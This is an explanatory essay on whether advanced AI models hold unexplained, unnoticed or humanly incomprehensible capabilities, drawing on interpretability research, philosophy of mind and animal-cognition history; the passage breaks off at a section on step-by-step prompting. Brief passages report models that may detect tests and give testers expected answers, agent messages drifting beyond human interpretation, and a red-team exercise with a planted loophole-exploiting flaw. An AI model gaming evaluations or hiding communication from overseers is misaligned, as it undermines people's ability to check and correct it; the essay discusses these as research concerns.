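# Unexplained capabilities in large AI models, and whether people can recognise what AI systems already do

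## The claim and the terms it needs

Large AI models are computer systems that get their abilities from training on large amounts of text, images or other data, rather than from instructions written by a programmer. The best known are language models such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude. They take in text and produce text, and people now also use them to write software and work on open problems in mathematics. Some researchers and writers think the most advanced large AI models may already do things that people have not noticed, cannot explain or could not understand even if shown, much as animals live among human activities for which they have no concepts.

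That is really three claims, and it is easy to mistake evidence for one of them for evidence for another. Take a capability to be a task that a system can perform under some achievable conditions, whether or not anyone has yet seen it do so. Then:

1. An unexplained capability is one that people can observe and name, but whose mechanism they cannot describe. A language model summarises a financial document well, and nobody can say why it chose this word over that one.
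2. An unrecognised capability is one that a system has and nobody has noticed or tested. Imagine a model sold to answer customers' complaints that could also read a dead form of shorthand, if anyone had ever pasted in a page of it.
3. An incomprehensible capability is one that people could not grasp even after someone had shown it to them and taught it. Imagine a solution to a problem in physics that works, and that no physicist can follow after years of patient instruction.

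None of these follows from the one before it. The summary is unexplained, but everybody who uses a chatbot has seen one, so a missing explanation is no sign of a hidden ability. The shorthand would be a hidden ability, but a dull one once somebody tried it: people invented shorthand, and a clerk can learn it. Nor can one skip from the first claim to the third, since a mechanism may lack an explanation only because nobody has done the work yet. (The physics solution, for its part, need not be hidden at all. Engineers could build on it every day and still not follow it.)

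The three claims also need different evidence. The first is about the state of a science in a given year, the second is about which tests people have thought to run, and the third is about the limits of human minds. A puzzled first reaction is not enough to establish the third, because someone has to make a proper attempt to teach people the thing in question and fail.

### Who makes which claim

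The people who build the models openly make the first claim. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that outsiders are often alarmed to learn that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work", and that they are right to be. The example of the financial summary is his. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, compares studying these systems to neuroscience: researchers discover small mechanisms inside, while the action of the whole "evades a description we can fully understand". Both men lead work at companies that gain from a reputation for powerful technology, so it matters that academics agree. David Bau, who studies the insides of neural networks at Northeastern University, calls their workings one of the mysteries of AI in Persuasion's *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*.

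*A Moment in Time for AI* (Horvitz, 2024) describes capabilities emerging faster than anyone's understanding of the principles beneath them. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, developed the point in a 2026 editorial in *Science* with Robert West of EPFL, the Swiss technical university in Lausanne. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI*, the editorial describes several ways understanding could shrink. AI systems now help to design and refine other AI systems, which can leave the results visible while the mechanisms get harder to explain. Horvitz and West call this operational opacity. AI agents also exchange messages with one another, and these may drift away from human language and reasoning until outsiders can no longer interpret them (interactional opacity). Agents that stay with one person for a long time may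 build detailed models of that person's preferences and fears, without the person learning as much about the agent. Models may come to detect tests and produce what the tester expects. Finally, people may "gradually lose interest in understanding and guiding AI".

Most of this applies the first claim to future systems. The worry about models that detect tests is relevant to the second claim, because an evaluator who sees only the expected answers may miss what a system can do. Horvitz and West write of development cycles in "high-dimensional spaces that resist intuition", which sounds like the third claim. But they also want systems that contribute to their own development to generate explanations that people can examine, and they think even partial understanding helps catch risks early. That advice would make little sense if people could not follow an explanation when given one.

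Statements of the second claim are vaguer. Pachocki writes that as AI surpasses people on more and more axes, it is getting harder to understand "exactly how capable it is". VandeHei and Allen (2026), in the Axios column *Behind the Curtain*, report that the companies do not know what their models are truly capable of when the models work autonomously alongside other agents. Commonplace's *Measuring Machine Intelligence with Chris Painter*, an interview with the president of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, starts from the premise that measurement has lagged behind the systems. None of them names a hidden ability, and none could, since naming one would mean that someone had recognised it. The evidence for this claim can only be abilities that people found late, which show that abilities can go unnoticed but not how many remain so.

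The third claim has the fewest defenders, and they mostly present it as a prediction. Mario Krenn, a physicist at the University of Tübingen, expects computers to produce solutions in physics that physicists can no longer understand, and he finds that prospect unacceptable. His remarks are available here only at third hand, through 72news.ru's *Физик описал антиутопию будущего науки из-за ИИ* (2026), which relays an extract in *MIT Technology Review* from a book by the science journalist Grace Huckins. Krenn also thinks that tools, perhaps neural networks themselves, could break such solutions into pieces small enough for people to handle. If that works, the solutions are not incomprehensible in the strict sense, because people can understand them with help. In *‘Naches’ for our Machines*, the writer Samuel Arbesman says he believes that human brains have profound limits when facing some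 kinds of complexity. He does not think that people are already surrounded by things their minds cannot grasp, "but we might be getting there".

Some of the strongest wording describes a weaker claim. The Institute for Futures Studies' *AI's inherent incomprehensibility is a unique flaw* takes its title from an interview about why people need explanations. Someone needs one to appeal a decision, and an inventor who wants to improve on a pair of scissors must first understand the lever. These are good reasons to want explanations, but they don't show that explanations are impossible. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) limits its claim to the vocabulary we have now, and people can coin new words and learn them.

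It also matters what is being explained. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) separates understanding a phenomenon from understanding how an AI system generates its outputs. It cites the philosopher Emily Sullivan, who argued in 2022 that people can understand a phenomenon through a model without knowing every detail of how the model works. A biologist might learn something about proteins from a model without being able to follow its calculations. But Amodei notes that the patterns models find in DNA and protein data are often hard for people to understand and give no biological insight, and that interpretability (the study of a model's internal computation) has only recently begun to help.

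Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, disputes even the first claim, or at least the suggestion that it will always hold. In an October 2026 essay, which Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* describes, he blames the apparent opacity of neural networks largely on bad tools and a failure of imagination. One of his examples is a well-known neuron, one of the small computing units of a network, from a model that recognises images. Researchers used to cite it as proof that networks jumble concepts together, because it fired for both the faces of foxes and the fronts of cars. Cammarata thinks it detects pointy things, since it also fires for cats' faces and pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. He then went back to GPT-2 XL, an early language model with 307,200 neurons, of which he had interpreted 1.7% in 2023. Using modern AI tools,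 he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have just one main meaning.

A sample of 500 is large enough for that percentage, since chance alone would move it by only about four points either way. The doubt is about how much a neuron's "one main meaning" explains. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replies that understanding some of what a neuron does will not guarantee a complete picture, since it may play a quite different part when it fires in combination with others. Nobody knows yet whether the approach will scale to the far larger models now in use. Still, GPT-2 XL did not change between 2023 and 2026, so a jump like this is evidence against reading "unexplained" as "inexplicable".

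Others doubt the framing. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discusses why AI does not "think" or "reason" as people do, and how to measure it better. The political scientist Henry Farrell, in Programmable Mutter's *How should social science think about AI?*, treats AI as the latest in a series of social and economic shocks and complains that misleading metaphors drive much of the public debate. Both could be right without affecting the three claims, which concern tasks and mechanisms and do not require a machine to have a mind. But they give good reason to be wary of comparing people to animals in an alien city, a picture that readers can find persuasive before anyone has produced a case.

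### How training leaves the mechanism unknown

To make a language model, engineers write a program that describes a network, rather than writing what the model will say, as a person writes the lines for a video game character. The network consists of layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, adds up the results and passes them on. At the start the weights are random and the output is gibberish.

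Training then runs as a loop. The program feeds the network a stretch of text with the next word hidden, and the network computes a probability for every word that might come next. A formula turns the probability *p* that it gave to the true word into an error, *L* = −log *p*. A true word that got a probability of 0.5 yields an error of about 0.7, and one that got 0.01 yields about 4.6. The program next works out, for each weight separately, how much the error would rise if that weight were slightly larger, and moves the weight a small step the other way:

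new weight = old weight − η × ∂L/∂w

Here ∂L/∂w is that rate of change and η sets the size of the step. The program then moves on to the next stretch of text. In further training, the network attempts tasks and, as Bau describes it, the program strengthens the connections that led to right answers and weakens those that led to wrong ones. After billions of repetitions, the network performs well.

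That formula has no terms for grammar, geography or arithmetic. If reducing the network's error requires an internal method for adding numbers, the loop may produce one, but nobody chose the method and the loop leaves no record of it. At the end, the engineers have the full list of weights. Amodei compares the process to growing a plant on a trellis. The grower sets the conditions, but the exact structure of the plant is hard to predict or explain.

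Researchers can see all the numbers inside a model but do not yet know what they mean, which is why Thomas Fel, who studies vision models, prefers "glass box" to "black box" in Harvard University's *‘A beautiful puzzle’*. Bau points out that neuroscientists can spend five years on a handful of neurons, while a computer scientist can record billions of signals from an artificial network in minutes. A single weight means nothing alone, because it helps process countless different inputs and its effect depends on all the other weights. Individual neurons are not much easier to interpret. Anthropic's researchers found that a few neurons in language models had a clear meaning, but most responded to an incoherent mixture of words and ideas. They call this superposition, meaning that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons and letting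 the concepts overlap.

### Activations, features, probes and interventions

Amodei gives the example of a model that is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas and answers "Austin". This example is enough to introduce the working terms.

The network's activations are the internal numbers it computes while processing this question. They change with every input, whereas the weights stay fixed once training ends. A feature is a pattern in the activations that represents some property of the input or of the planned output. In Amodei's account, a "Dallas" feature triggers a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" together with "capital" then triggers "Austin". A concept is a reusable unit of knowledge that helps its holder solve new cases. For example, knowing which state a city belongs to helps with many other questions. Researchers who look for a concept in a network usually look for a feature.

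To check whether a model's activations contain "Texas", a researcher can use a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations to test whether they contain a given piece of information. The researcher records activations for many questions, half of them about places in Texas. The classifier multiplies each activation by a number, adds up the results and outputs "Texas" if the sum passes a threshold. Training finds the numbers that make it right as often as possible. If the classifier also does well on new questions, the information is there. But if every Texan question in training named Dallas or Houston, the classifier may have learned only to detect those two names, so the researcher should test it on questions about other places in Texas, such as El Paso.

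Even a perfect probe cannot show whether the network uses the information. Testing that requires an intervention, which means changing an activation on purpose to see whether the output changes as the proposed explanation predicts. If the model uses the "Texas" pattern to produce its answer, replacing it with the pattern for California should change "Austin" to "Sacramento". If the model still answers "Austin", the explanation is wrong or incomplete. Anthropic performed a cruder intervention when it amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, which then mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations. This shows that the feature can drive the output, but not what it does at its ordinary strength.

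Bau reduces his field to two questions, what information a network contains and what information it uses. Probes roughly address the first and interventions the second, but neither comes close to giving a full inventory. Anthropic used sparse autoencoders, second networks that rewrite activations as sums of a few features, to find over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Amodei guesses that even a small model may hold a billion or more concepts, in which case those features cover about 3% at best.

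### Testing behaviour and examining the computation

People can investigate what a model can do in two ways. Evaluation tests its behaviour on chosen tasks, while interpretability examines its internal computation. Text in which a model appears to reason aloud counts as behaviour because, as Bau notes, it is another output of the network and not a fully faithful account of what happens inside.

An evaluation can show quite directly that a capability exists. Its score is a lower bound, because much depends on elicitation, which means finding the prompt, tools, sampling or training that makes a system show a capability it has. Interpretability does not depend on the model performing well during a test, but it finds parts of the model, and it may be far from obvious what those parts do together. Investigators can combine the two methods. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team deliberately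 gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and other teams had to find out what was wrong. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. But the searching teams knew there was a flaw to find, and the organisers knew what it was, so they could tell when a team had found it.

Ordinary benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, have the same two requirements. Somebody must be able to describe the task, and somebody must be able to check the answer. An unrecognised capability fails the first requirement, because nobody writes a test for something nobody has thought of. The mathematician Hector Zenil observes in Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) that most tests, even those for language models, are based on what one would expect of an intelligent human. His team tried to avoid this with a test based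 on the mathematical theory of randomness, which asks models to find the rule behind short sequences and continue them. This removes some human expectations from the scoring, but people still had to decide to test sequences.

An incomprehensible capability threatens the second support less than one might think, because some results can be checked without an explanation. Anyone can check a weather forecast by waiting until the next day, and so can recognise that a system forecasts well without understanding how it does so. When events will not settle whether a result is right, or will not do so soon, someone has to judge it. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) argues that this check cannot rest wholly on the systems under examination, and that it needs people who understand the subject until there is an independent way to confirm that those systems are reliable. Training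 has a similar bias towards what is easy to check. Pachocki writes that current methods generally improve easily measured capabilities faster than those that are hard to quantify, which makes a system's overall level harder to judge.

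## Animal minds as a comparison

People who compare humanity's position to that of animals in a city are usually making one of two arguments. The first is that animals lack concepts that people have, so people may lack concepts that an AI system has, and may be unable to understand some of its capabilities. The second is that scientists have repeatedly missed abilities in the animals they study, so AI systems may also have abilities that researchers haven't recognised. The second argument gives no reason to think that people couldn't understand those abilities.

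### From animals' limits to human limits

Spelled out, the argument about concepts has five premises:

1. Animals lack some concepts that people have.
2. They lack them because their minds cannot form those concepts, and not just because nobody has taught them.
3. Human minds have limits of the same kind.
4. An AI system could form concepts that lie beyond the human limits.
5. Some AI systems have already done so, and use those concepts in what they do.

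Hardly anyone would dispute premise 1. In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn gives the example of a monkey, which presumably cannot think about electrons. He calls a type of mind M "cognitively closed" with respect to a property P if and only if M's procedures for forming concepts cannot extend to a grasp of P. Monkeys may be able to grasp properties that rats cannot, and humans may be able to grasp properties that monkeys cannot. A property can be real even if a mind is closed to it, just as the monkey's own body contains electrons.

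The word "cannot" in that definition makes premise 2 harder to establish. In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025), the physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram compares people, who have about 100 billion neurons, with cats, who have 100 million or so. People have compositional language, in which words combine into an unlimited range of sentences, and cats seem not to. But Wolfram also considers that cats and dogs may lack such language only because they have no equipment for talking and would find typing with their paws too laborious. I don't think anyone would use that explanation for their failure to understand electrons. Still, the usual evidence that an animal cannot do something is that it failed a test, and such failures have often misled people. The more weight one gives to those mistakes, the less sure one can be of what animals are unable to grasp.

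For premise 3, McGinn mostly appeals to modesty. He argues that minds, like bodies, are biological products, and that nothing guarantees the human mind can solve every problem it can recognise. He challenges anyone who disagrees to make the same claim about Cro-Magnon man. He also imagines a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it has perceived. It could watch a kettle boil and wonder why the water turns to steam, but it would never find out, because the explanation involves molecules, which it cannot perceive. He thinks people are in this position when they try to explain how the brain produces consciousness, and that we may be like five-year-olds trying to understand relativity.

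A few five-year-olds do grow up to learn relativity, though. McGinn himself calls a long history of failure "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive", and one of his examples shows why. John Locke thought in the seventeenth century that the true science of matter would be forever beyond us, and McGinn grants that Locke now seems to have been wrong. Human minds quite possibly have limits, but people have a poor record of saying where those limits are.

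In *The Brain and its Boundaries*, a review of the book in which McGinn expanded his argument, Dennett (1991) accepted that some things might be forever beyond human understanding, but he objected to the comparison with a monkey. A monkey cannot understand the answers to questions about electrons, but it cannot understand the questions either, so it "isn't baffled, not even a little bit". Dennett argued that the case for human closure requires an example of a creature that definitely understands a question and definitely cannot understand its answer. McGinn had offered two possible examples: a man born blind, who cannot grasp what it is like to see red, and people in general, who cannot conceive of what a bat experiences when it navigates by echoes. Dennett replied that McGinn had assumed both claims without arguing for them.

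This objection matters for AI because people can usually say what task a system is performing. A biologist who asks why a model predicted one shape for a protein and not another understands the question, so she is better placed than the monkey. The monkey is a fair comparison only for AI activities that people don't recognise as activities. Nobody can give an example of an activity they don't recognise, so it would be odd to treat the lack of examples as evidence either way.

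Finding a theory hard to understand is also different from being unable to arrive at it. Vlerick and Boudry (2017) use this distinction to argue against McGinn in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*. Quantum physics seems a good example. Dennett recalls Richard Feynman's remark that nobody understands it, but physicists found the theory, teach it to undergraduates and calculate with it to many decimal places.

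### An attempt at a proof

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, makes two impossibility claims in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Unexplainability means that some decisions have no explanation that is both 100% accurate and comprehensible. Incomprehensibility means that, for some decisions, no human could completely understand any 100% accurate explanation.

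His main argument for unexplainability comes from data compression. Treat a decision, together with the model and data that produced it, as one long string of binary digits. An explanation is then a shorter string from which one can recover everything relevant. There are 2^N strings of length N. The number of shorter strings, including the empty one, is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(N−1) = 2^N − 1

which is one too few. (For N = 3 there are eight strings and only seven shorter ones.) However cleverly one pairs them up, at least one string of length N has no shorter version that preserves all its information. So some decisions may have no accurate explanation shorter than the model itself, and a copy of the model explains nothing.

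The counting is correct, but it covers all possible strings. The argument does not show that the decisions of real systems are among the strings that cannot be shortened. A network that predicts well has picked up regularities in its data, and regularities make a shorter description possible.

Yampolskiy's argument also depends heavily on requiring explanations to be 100% accurate, a standard that no explanation of a war or a fever has ever met. He imagines a mortgage lender whose network looks at a hundred facts about each applicant. An explanation that mentions only the two most important does leave out 98 others that contributed to the decision. But if the lender varies those 98 facts and the decision stays the same, the applicant has lost very little by not hearing about them. If the decision changes, the lender has learned that the explanation was a bad one.

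He also argues that people could never fully understand some possible minds, because a human mind has a finite number of possible states and those minds have far more. But a person can understand a thing without having a separate mental state for each of its states. A pocket calculator that adds two ten-digit numbers accepts about 10^20 different pairs. Listing them at one pair a second would take about 40 billion human lifetimes, yet a child who has learned to carry the one understands how to add any of them.

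He also predicts that people will meet a barrier at concepts that require an IQ above 250, since nobody has ever scored that high. This prediction is even weaker. IQ scores compare people with one another, so a score that nobody reaches does not correspond to any known level of difficulty.

Even if Yampolskiy's argument worked, it would not support premise 5, because he writes mainly about a superintelligent AI acting in new and unrestricted domains. He regards simple systems with narrow jobs as explainable and comprehensible, with a range of cases between these and superintelligence.

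### Concepts without words

Wolfram's essay is more helpful on premise 4. Researchers often find clusters in a neural network's activations, and Wolfram treats these as concepts that the network has discovered. Today's networks may already contain millions of them, while human languages tend to have about 30,000 common words, so most of the clusters have no name. Wolfram is not sure how many are useful ideas and how many are accidents of how one network compresses its data. But people can lack a name for a concept and still be able to understand it. Wolfram points out that people could invent words for all the detailed patterns of clouds, but have not felt the need to.

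He does expect bigger brains to have abstractions to which people are "basically blind", and he compares a person listening to such a mind to a dog that hears a conversation about philosophy and catches only the occasional "sit" or "fetch". But he expects the bigger brain could give a rough approximation that we could follow. He is optimistic because of his decades designing a programming language. Some of its constructs operate on other operations rather than on data (one of them takes any operation and applies it repeatedly). Users typically spend months or years getting used to particular cases. Then they grasp the general idea, often rather quickly, and can start on the next level. Several ideas that once seemed abstruse to nearly everyone can now be understood with education alone.

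A few ideas have resisted this treatment. Combinators, a notation more than a century old, represent even addition as pure structure, and most people find them almost impenetrable. Wolfram suspects that they are beyond all brain-like systems, including bigger ones. He thinks the same of computationally irreducible processes, whose outcomes one can find only by running them step by step. On his account, all brains rely on finding shortcuts where they exist, and a bigger brain would find more of them. This leaves open whether a person could learn a given shortcut after someone else had found it.

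None of the three writers argues for premise 5 or reports the failed attempt at teaching that would be needed to support it. McGinn writes about consciousness, Wolfram imagines minds larger than any that exist, and Yampolskiy writes about superintelligence.

### Universal explainers

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a pioneer of quantum computing, rejects premise 3. According to *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, he argues in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that everything in the world has an explanation and that no explanation is out of people's reach. He calls a being with this power a universal explainer, and thinks an AI would be one too.

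Deutsch's argument draws on the theory of computation. Machines below a certain threshold can do only particular jobs, while a machine above it is universal, meaning that with enough memory and time it can run any program that any other computer can run. Better hardware makes a universal machine faster but doesn't add to the programs it can run in principle. Deutsch believes that people crossed a similar threshold in their ability to explain things. If that is right, an AI could think faster than we do and hold more in mind, but people could make up the difference with time and external memory. On this view, animals never crossed the threshold, so we can't use their relation to us to predict our relation to AI. The Christian Transhumanist Association's *David Deutsch & Humanity's Infinite Reach*, the notes to a podcast interview, describes the conclusion as "no categorical difference" between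 us and a superintelligent AI.

The weak point in Deutsch's argument is the step from computing to understanding. The LessWrong post gives the example of its author in kindergarten. He could have learned to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic and so, with patience, carried out any computation, but he would have had no idea why he was doing any of it. Deutsch therefore needs a reason beyond people's ability to execute every program to think that they can understand every explanation.

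Time and memory are a problem too. The interviewer on the Dwarkesh Podcast doubted that people can expand them as easily as Deutsch supposes, and pointed out that between 21% and 24% of Americans are at the lowest level of an adult literacy survey, where people may struggle to total a bank deposit slip. Perhaps some of them could explain quantum computing if they had been educated differently. But Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, suggests making the practical limit exact by estimating how fast a person can learn a given task and checking whether learning it would take more than 120 years. If so, no human will ever learn it unaided, even if it is possible in principle.

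A commenter on *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* observes that if some things were beyond human thought, no human could think of an example. Science's many successes include only things people can explain, so they are not a fair sample from which to conclude that everything can be explained.

Whether or not Deutsch is entirely right, people have writing and instruments that monkeys lack, so what an unaided human brain can grasp is a poor guide to what people can grasp. Dennett points out that the brains we are born with are probably incapable of long division, let alone calculus, without pencil and paper. Wolfram estimates that an adult can hold five to seven items in working memory, but a page can hold hundreds, and the next generation can build on what is written there. Instruments similarly extend the senses. A radio receiver, for example, picks up waves that no one can see.

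Tools can also produce a result without adding to anyone's understanding. Yampolskiy lists things that AI can do and people cannot, such as recovering a password from the sound of someone typing it. People can easily mistake being unable to do something for being unable to understand it. Few people could learn to recover a password by ear, but the principle is easy to explain, because different keys make slightly different sounds.

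The other difference is that language models learn from human text. They form concepts largely because those concepts help to predict what people write, so their concepts probably overlap heavily with human ones. Humans did not learn concepts such as the electron from monkeys, so nothing comparable connects our concepts to theirs. Wolfram likewise expects two brains to be able to translate between their descriptions of the world if they have sampled similar experience, and is less confident if they have sampled "different slices of reality". There is therefore less reason to expect overlap in a system that learns from protein sequences or by playing games against itself. The same applies to a language model as its training moves from imitating text to finding answers that a program can check.

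### Strange intelligence

Yampolskiy, who is as pessimistic as anyone about understanding AI, denies that human abilities include all those of other animals. His view conflicts with the easiest way to picture the argument from animals, as a ladder with rats below monkeys, monkeys below people and AI on some higher rung. Dolphins, elephants, mice and people are each good at overlapping but different sets of things. Animals cannot learn chess, for example, and people cannot learn to speak the way animals do among themselves.

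The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the idea that intelligence can be ranked on a single scale. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a vast number of possible goals and environments, and no correct way to weigh them against each other. One formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, while an equally plausible formula might give a very different number.

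They classify intelligence as familiar if it resembles ours and strange if it does not, rather than as more or less intelligent. The resemblance may be in what a system does or in how it does it. A dog's intelligence is mostly more familiar than an octopus's, and an AI system's is the strangest we have met. We should expect such a system to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, and to mix remarkable insight with silly mistakes even within a single domain.

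When a person succeeds at one task, we infer that they have many other abilities. Someone who can explain a contract, for example, can almost certainly count the people in a room. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that we have no right to make such inferences when testing AI, whether from success or from failure. A high score on an IQ test does not show that a system has the other abilities that tend to go with high scores in people, and a ridiculous mistake does not show that it is generally stupid, any more than optical illusions show that people are.

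How much this advice matters depends on how strongly the abilities of AI systems are correlated. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that the correlation is weak, citing animals, variation among people and the unfamiliar architecture of AI, but they do not measure it. A ridiculous mistake can still be dangerous whatever else a system does well, as when a driving system misreads a stop sign. But if they are even roughly right, a system could have an unrecognised capability closely related to a task it fails embarrassingly, and few people would think to look for it there.

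This has mixed implications for the argument about concepts. If minds cannot be ranked on a single scale, there is no reason to expect the gap between AI and us to resemble the gap between us and monkeys. But two minds could still each grasp something the other cannot.

### Abilities that researchers missed

Scientists who study animals have long dealt with strange intelligence. Gibbons, the small apes of Southeast Asia, once seemed conspicuously bad at using tools. When experimenters put tools for getting food on the ground in front of them, the gibbons did not pick them up. As the magazine Asterisk explains, gibbons live in trees, and their hands are good for swinging from branches but bad for lifting things off a flat surface. When experimenters hung the tools from a branch, the gibbons readily used them.

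The original test required a gibbon both to see how the tool could be used and to get hold of it. When a gibbon failed, the experimenter could not tell which of these was the problem. Moving the tool changed only how hard it was to get hold of, so the gibbons' improvement showed that they had been able to see its use all along. Asterisk compares this to adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt, which often led early language models to solve a mathematical problem they had previously got wrong.

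Mirror tests of elephants had a similar problem. In the usual test for self-recognition, an experimenter marks an animal's body where the animal can see the mark only in a mirror, and watches whether it uses the reflection to find the mark. Elephants at first failed, but the mirrors were too small for them. In 2006 Joshua Plotnik, Frans de Waal and Diana Reiss gave three Asian elephants at the Bronx Zoo a mirror about two and a half metres square. One, Happy, repeatedly touched a white cross on her head with her trunk, but the other two did not touch their marks.

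One clear success is enough to show that an elephant can pass, but it reveals little about the two that failed. They may not have recognised themselves, or they may not have cared about a spot of paint, since elephants regularly throw dust over themselves.

Scientists' theories, as well as their clumsy apparatus, kept them from recognising what animals could do. Birds have no neocortex, the part of the brain that scientists associated with intelligence in mammals, so clever birds surprised them. Even Karl von Frisch, who worked out that honeybees dance to tell one another the direction and distance of flowers, said that a bee's brain is the size of a grass seed and "not made for thinking". The behaviourists, who wanted psychology to study only what an observer could measure, mostly watched rats press levers for food. As Asterisk argues, researchers who ran only such experiments could hardly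 have noticed a more complicated ability.

Asterisk also warns about the opposite bias. Researchers tend to choose animals they already find interesting, and they don't become famous for showing that a clever-looking act has a dull explanation. So the list of abilities discovered late partly reflects which results people wanted to publish.

### How bats find their way

Unlike with the gibbons and elephants, people could see what bats did. In 1793 the Italian priest and naturalist Lazzaro Spallanzani noticed that an owl blundered about once the candle in the room went out, while bats flew on without difficulty. He blinded some bats and released them in a room strung with threads, which they avoided as well as sighted bats did. He released other blinded bats outdoors, and when he later recaptured some, their stomachs were as full of insects as those of sighted bats.

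Louis Jurine, a surgeon in Geneva, then plugged the ears of bats, and they flew into things. To test whether discomfort from the plugs was the cause, Spallanzani fitted small tubes into bats' ears. The bats steered well when the tubes were open and collided with obstacles when they were blocked. By the end of the 1790s, he and Jurine had established that bats can navigate without sight and that they need their ears to do it.

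It was unclear what the bats could be hearing, since a flying bat was practically silent to Spallanzani. In 1795 the French anatomist Georges Cuvier, who did no experiments on the question, proposed that bats feel their way by a delicate sense of touch in their wings. Many zoologists preferred his account for more than a century, although it did not explain why a blocked ear should matter.

In 1938 Donald Griffin, a student at Harvard, took some bats to the physicist George Washington Pierce, who had built an apparatus for detecting sound too high for human ears. The bats were producing cries at around 50,000 vibrations a second, and people hear nothing above about 20,000. The apparatus picked up few cries while the bats were flying freely, and Pierce and Griffin left open whether the cries were for navigation. Over the next few years Griffin and Robert Galambos showed that bats use their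 cries to avoid obstacles, partly by holding the bats' mouths shut. A bat that could hear but not call hit obstacles much as a deafened one did. Griffin named the ability echolocation in 1944.

For nearly a century and a half, echolocation was an unexplained capability. Good experiments had shown that it existed and which organ it depended on, but nobody knew how it worked. A scientist in 1800 who refused to accept it until someone explained it would have been wrong for the rest of his life.

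The bats also tell against treating a long failure as a sign of cognitive closure. Spallanzani's contemporaries had no idea of navigation by inaudible echoes, and no amount of staring at bats would have given it to them. They lacked a detector, and a few neighbouring ideas from physics. Schoolchildren now learn how bats find their way. (What it feels like to be a bat that does so, which was McGinn's example, is a different question, and neither Pierce's apparatus nor Griffin's experiments answered it.)

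### Clever Hans and the opposite error

People made the opposite mistake with Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin who answered questions by tapping his hoof and seemed able to add, subtract and tell the time. His owner, a retired schoolteacher called Wilhelm von Osten, believed these abilities were real. In 1904 a commission led by the psychologist Carl Stumpf looked for trickery and found none. The questioners were indeed honest, but that did not prove that Hans could count.

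Stumpf's student Oskar Pfungst then changed one condition at a time. To find out whether Hans was using something the questioner knew, Pfungst arranged questions whose answers nobody present knew. In one test, von Osten whispered a number in the horse's ear, Pfungst whispered another, and neither man heard the other's number. Hans could not give the sum. He also failed when he could hear the questioner but not see him, so he was relying on something he saw.

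Pfungst next watched the people instead of the horse. After asking a question, they bent forward slightly to look at the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When Hans reached the right number, they relaxed and their heads rose slightly, and he stopped. Finally, Pfungst made these movements on purpose and found that he could start and stop the tapping whatever the question. This was an intervention, like those researchers now perform on a network's activations.

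The crowds were right that Hans had a remarkable ability, but they had misidentified it. He could read movements so small that the people who made them were unaware of them and a commission of experts had overlooked them.

Ten years before the commission met, the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan had published a rule, now known as Morgan's canon, against this kind of mistake. One should not explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one is enough. Morgan's own dog, Tony, could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had watched him learn, and knew that Tony had discovered the trick by accident while poking his head through the railings and had taken weeks to perfect it. A visitor who had not seen this might have thought Tony understood latches. Morgan later added that the rule allows an explanation by the higher faculty when there is independent evidence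 that the animal has it.

The canon is useful for deciding which explanation to test first. Pfungst could not have learned from it that Hans was reading people's faces and heads, and it would have been a bad reason to dismiss Spallanzani's findings about bats. Researchers can also take this caution too far. The behaviourists responded to credulous stories about animals by banning talk of mental states, and according to Asterisk, this made complicated abilities harder to notice for decades.

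The canon is also harder to apply to AI, because applying it requires knowing which faculties are higher and which are lower. Memorising the answers to thousands of exam questions is harder for a person than learning the subject, but it may well be easier for a language model. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* lists memorisation, approximate retrieval and the use of shortcuts among the reasons exams designed for people can give misleading results when an AI system takes them.

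Language models may be even better than Hans at responding to hints. Asterisk notes that developers optimise them to please people and that they are good at picking up a user's intentions. It also quotes Janus, a couple who spend long hours exploring such models, on how a user's beliefs about a model affect everything the user types and so shape the replies. Suppose a model answers a question correctly only after someone has reworded it five times. The model may have had the ability all along but been unable to use it with the earlier wordings, just as a gibbon may be able to use a tool but not pick it up from the ground. Or the last wording may have given the answer away, as von Osten's head movements did for Hans. Pfungst's method works here too if the successful wording is tested on new questions to which the person asking does not know the answers.

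## Language-model abilities discovered only after release

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, the family of language models from which ChatGPT descends, in May 2020. Nearly two years later, researchers in Tokyo and at Google found that adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised the share of arithmetic word problems one GPT-3 model solved from about 18% to about 79%, without any retraining.

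### Step-by-step prompting

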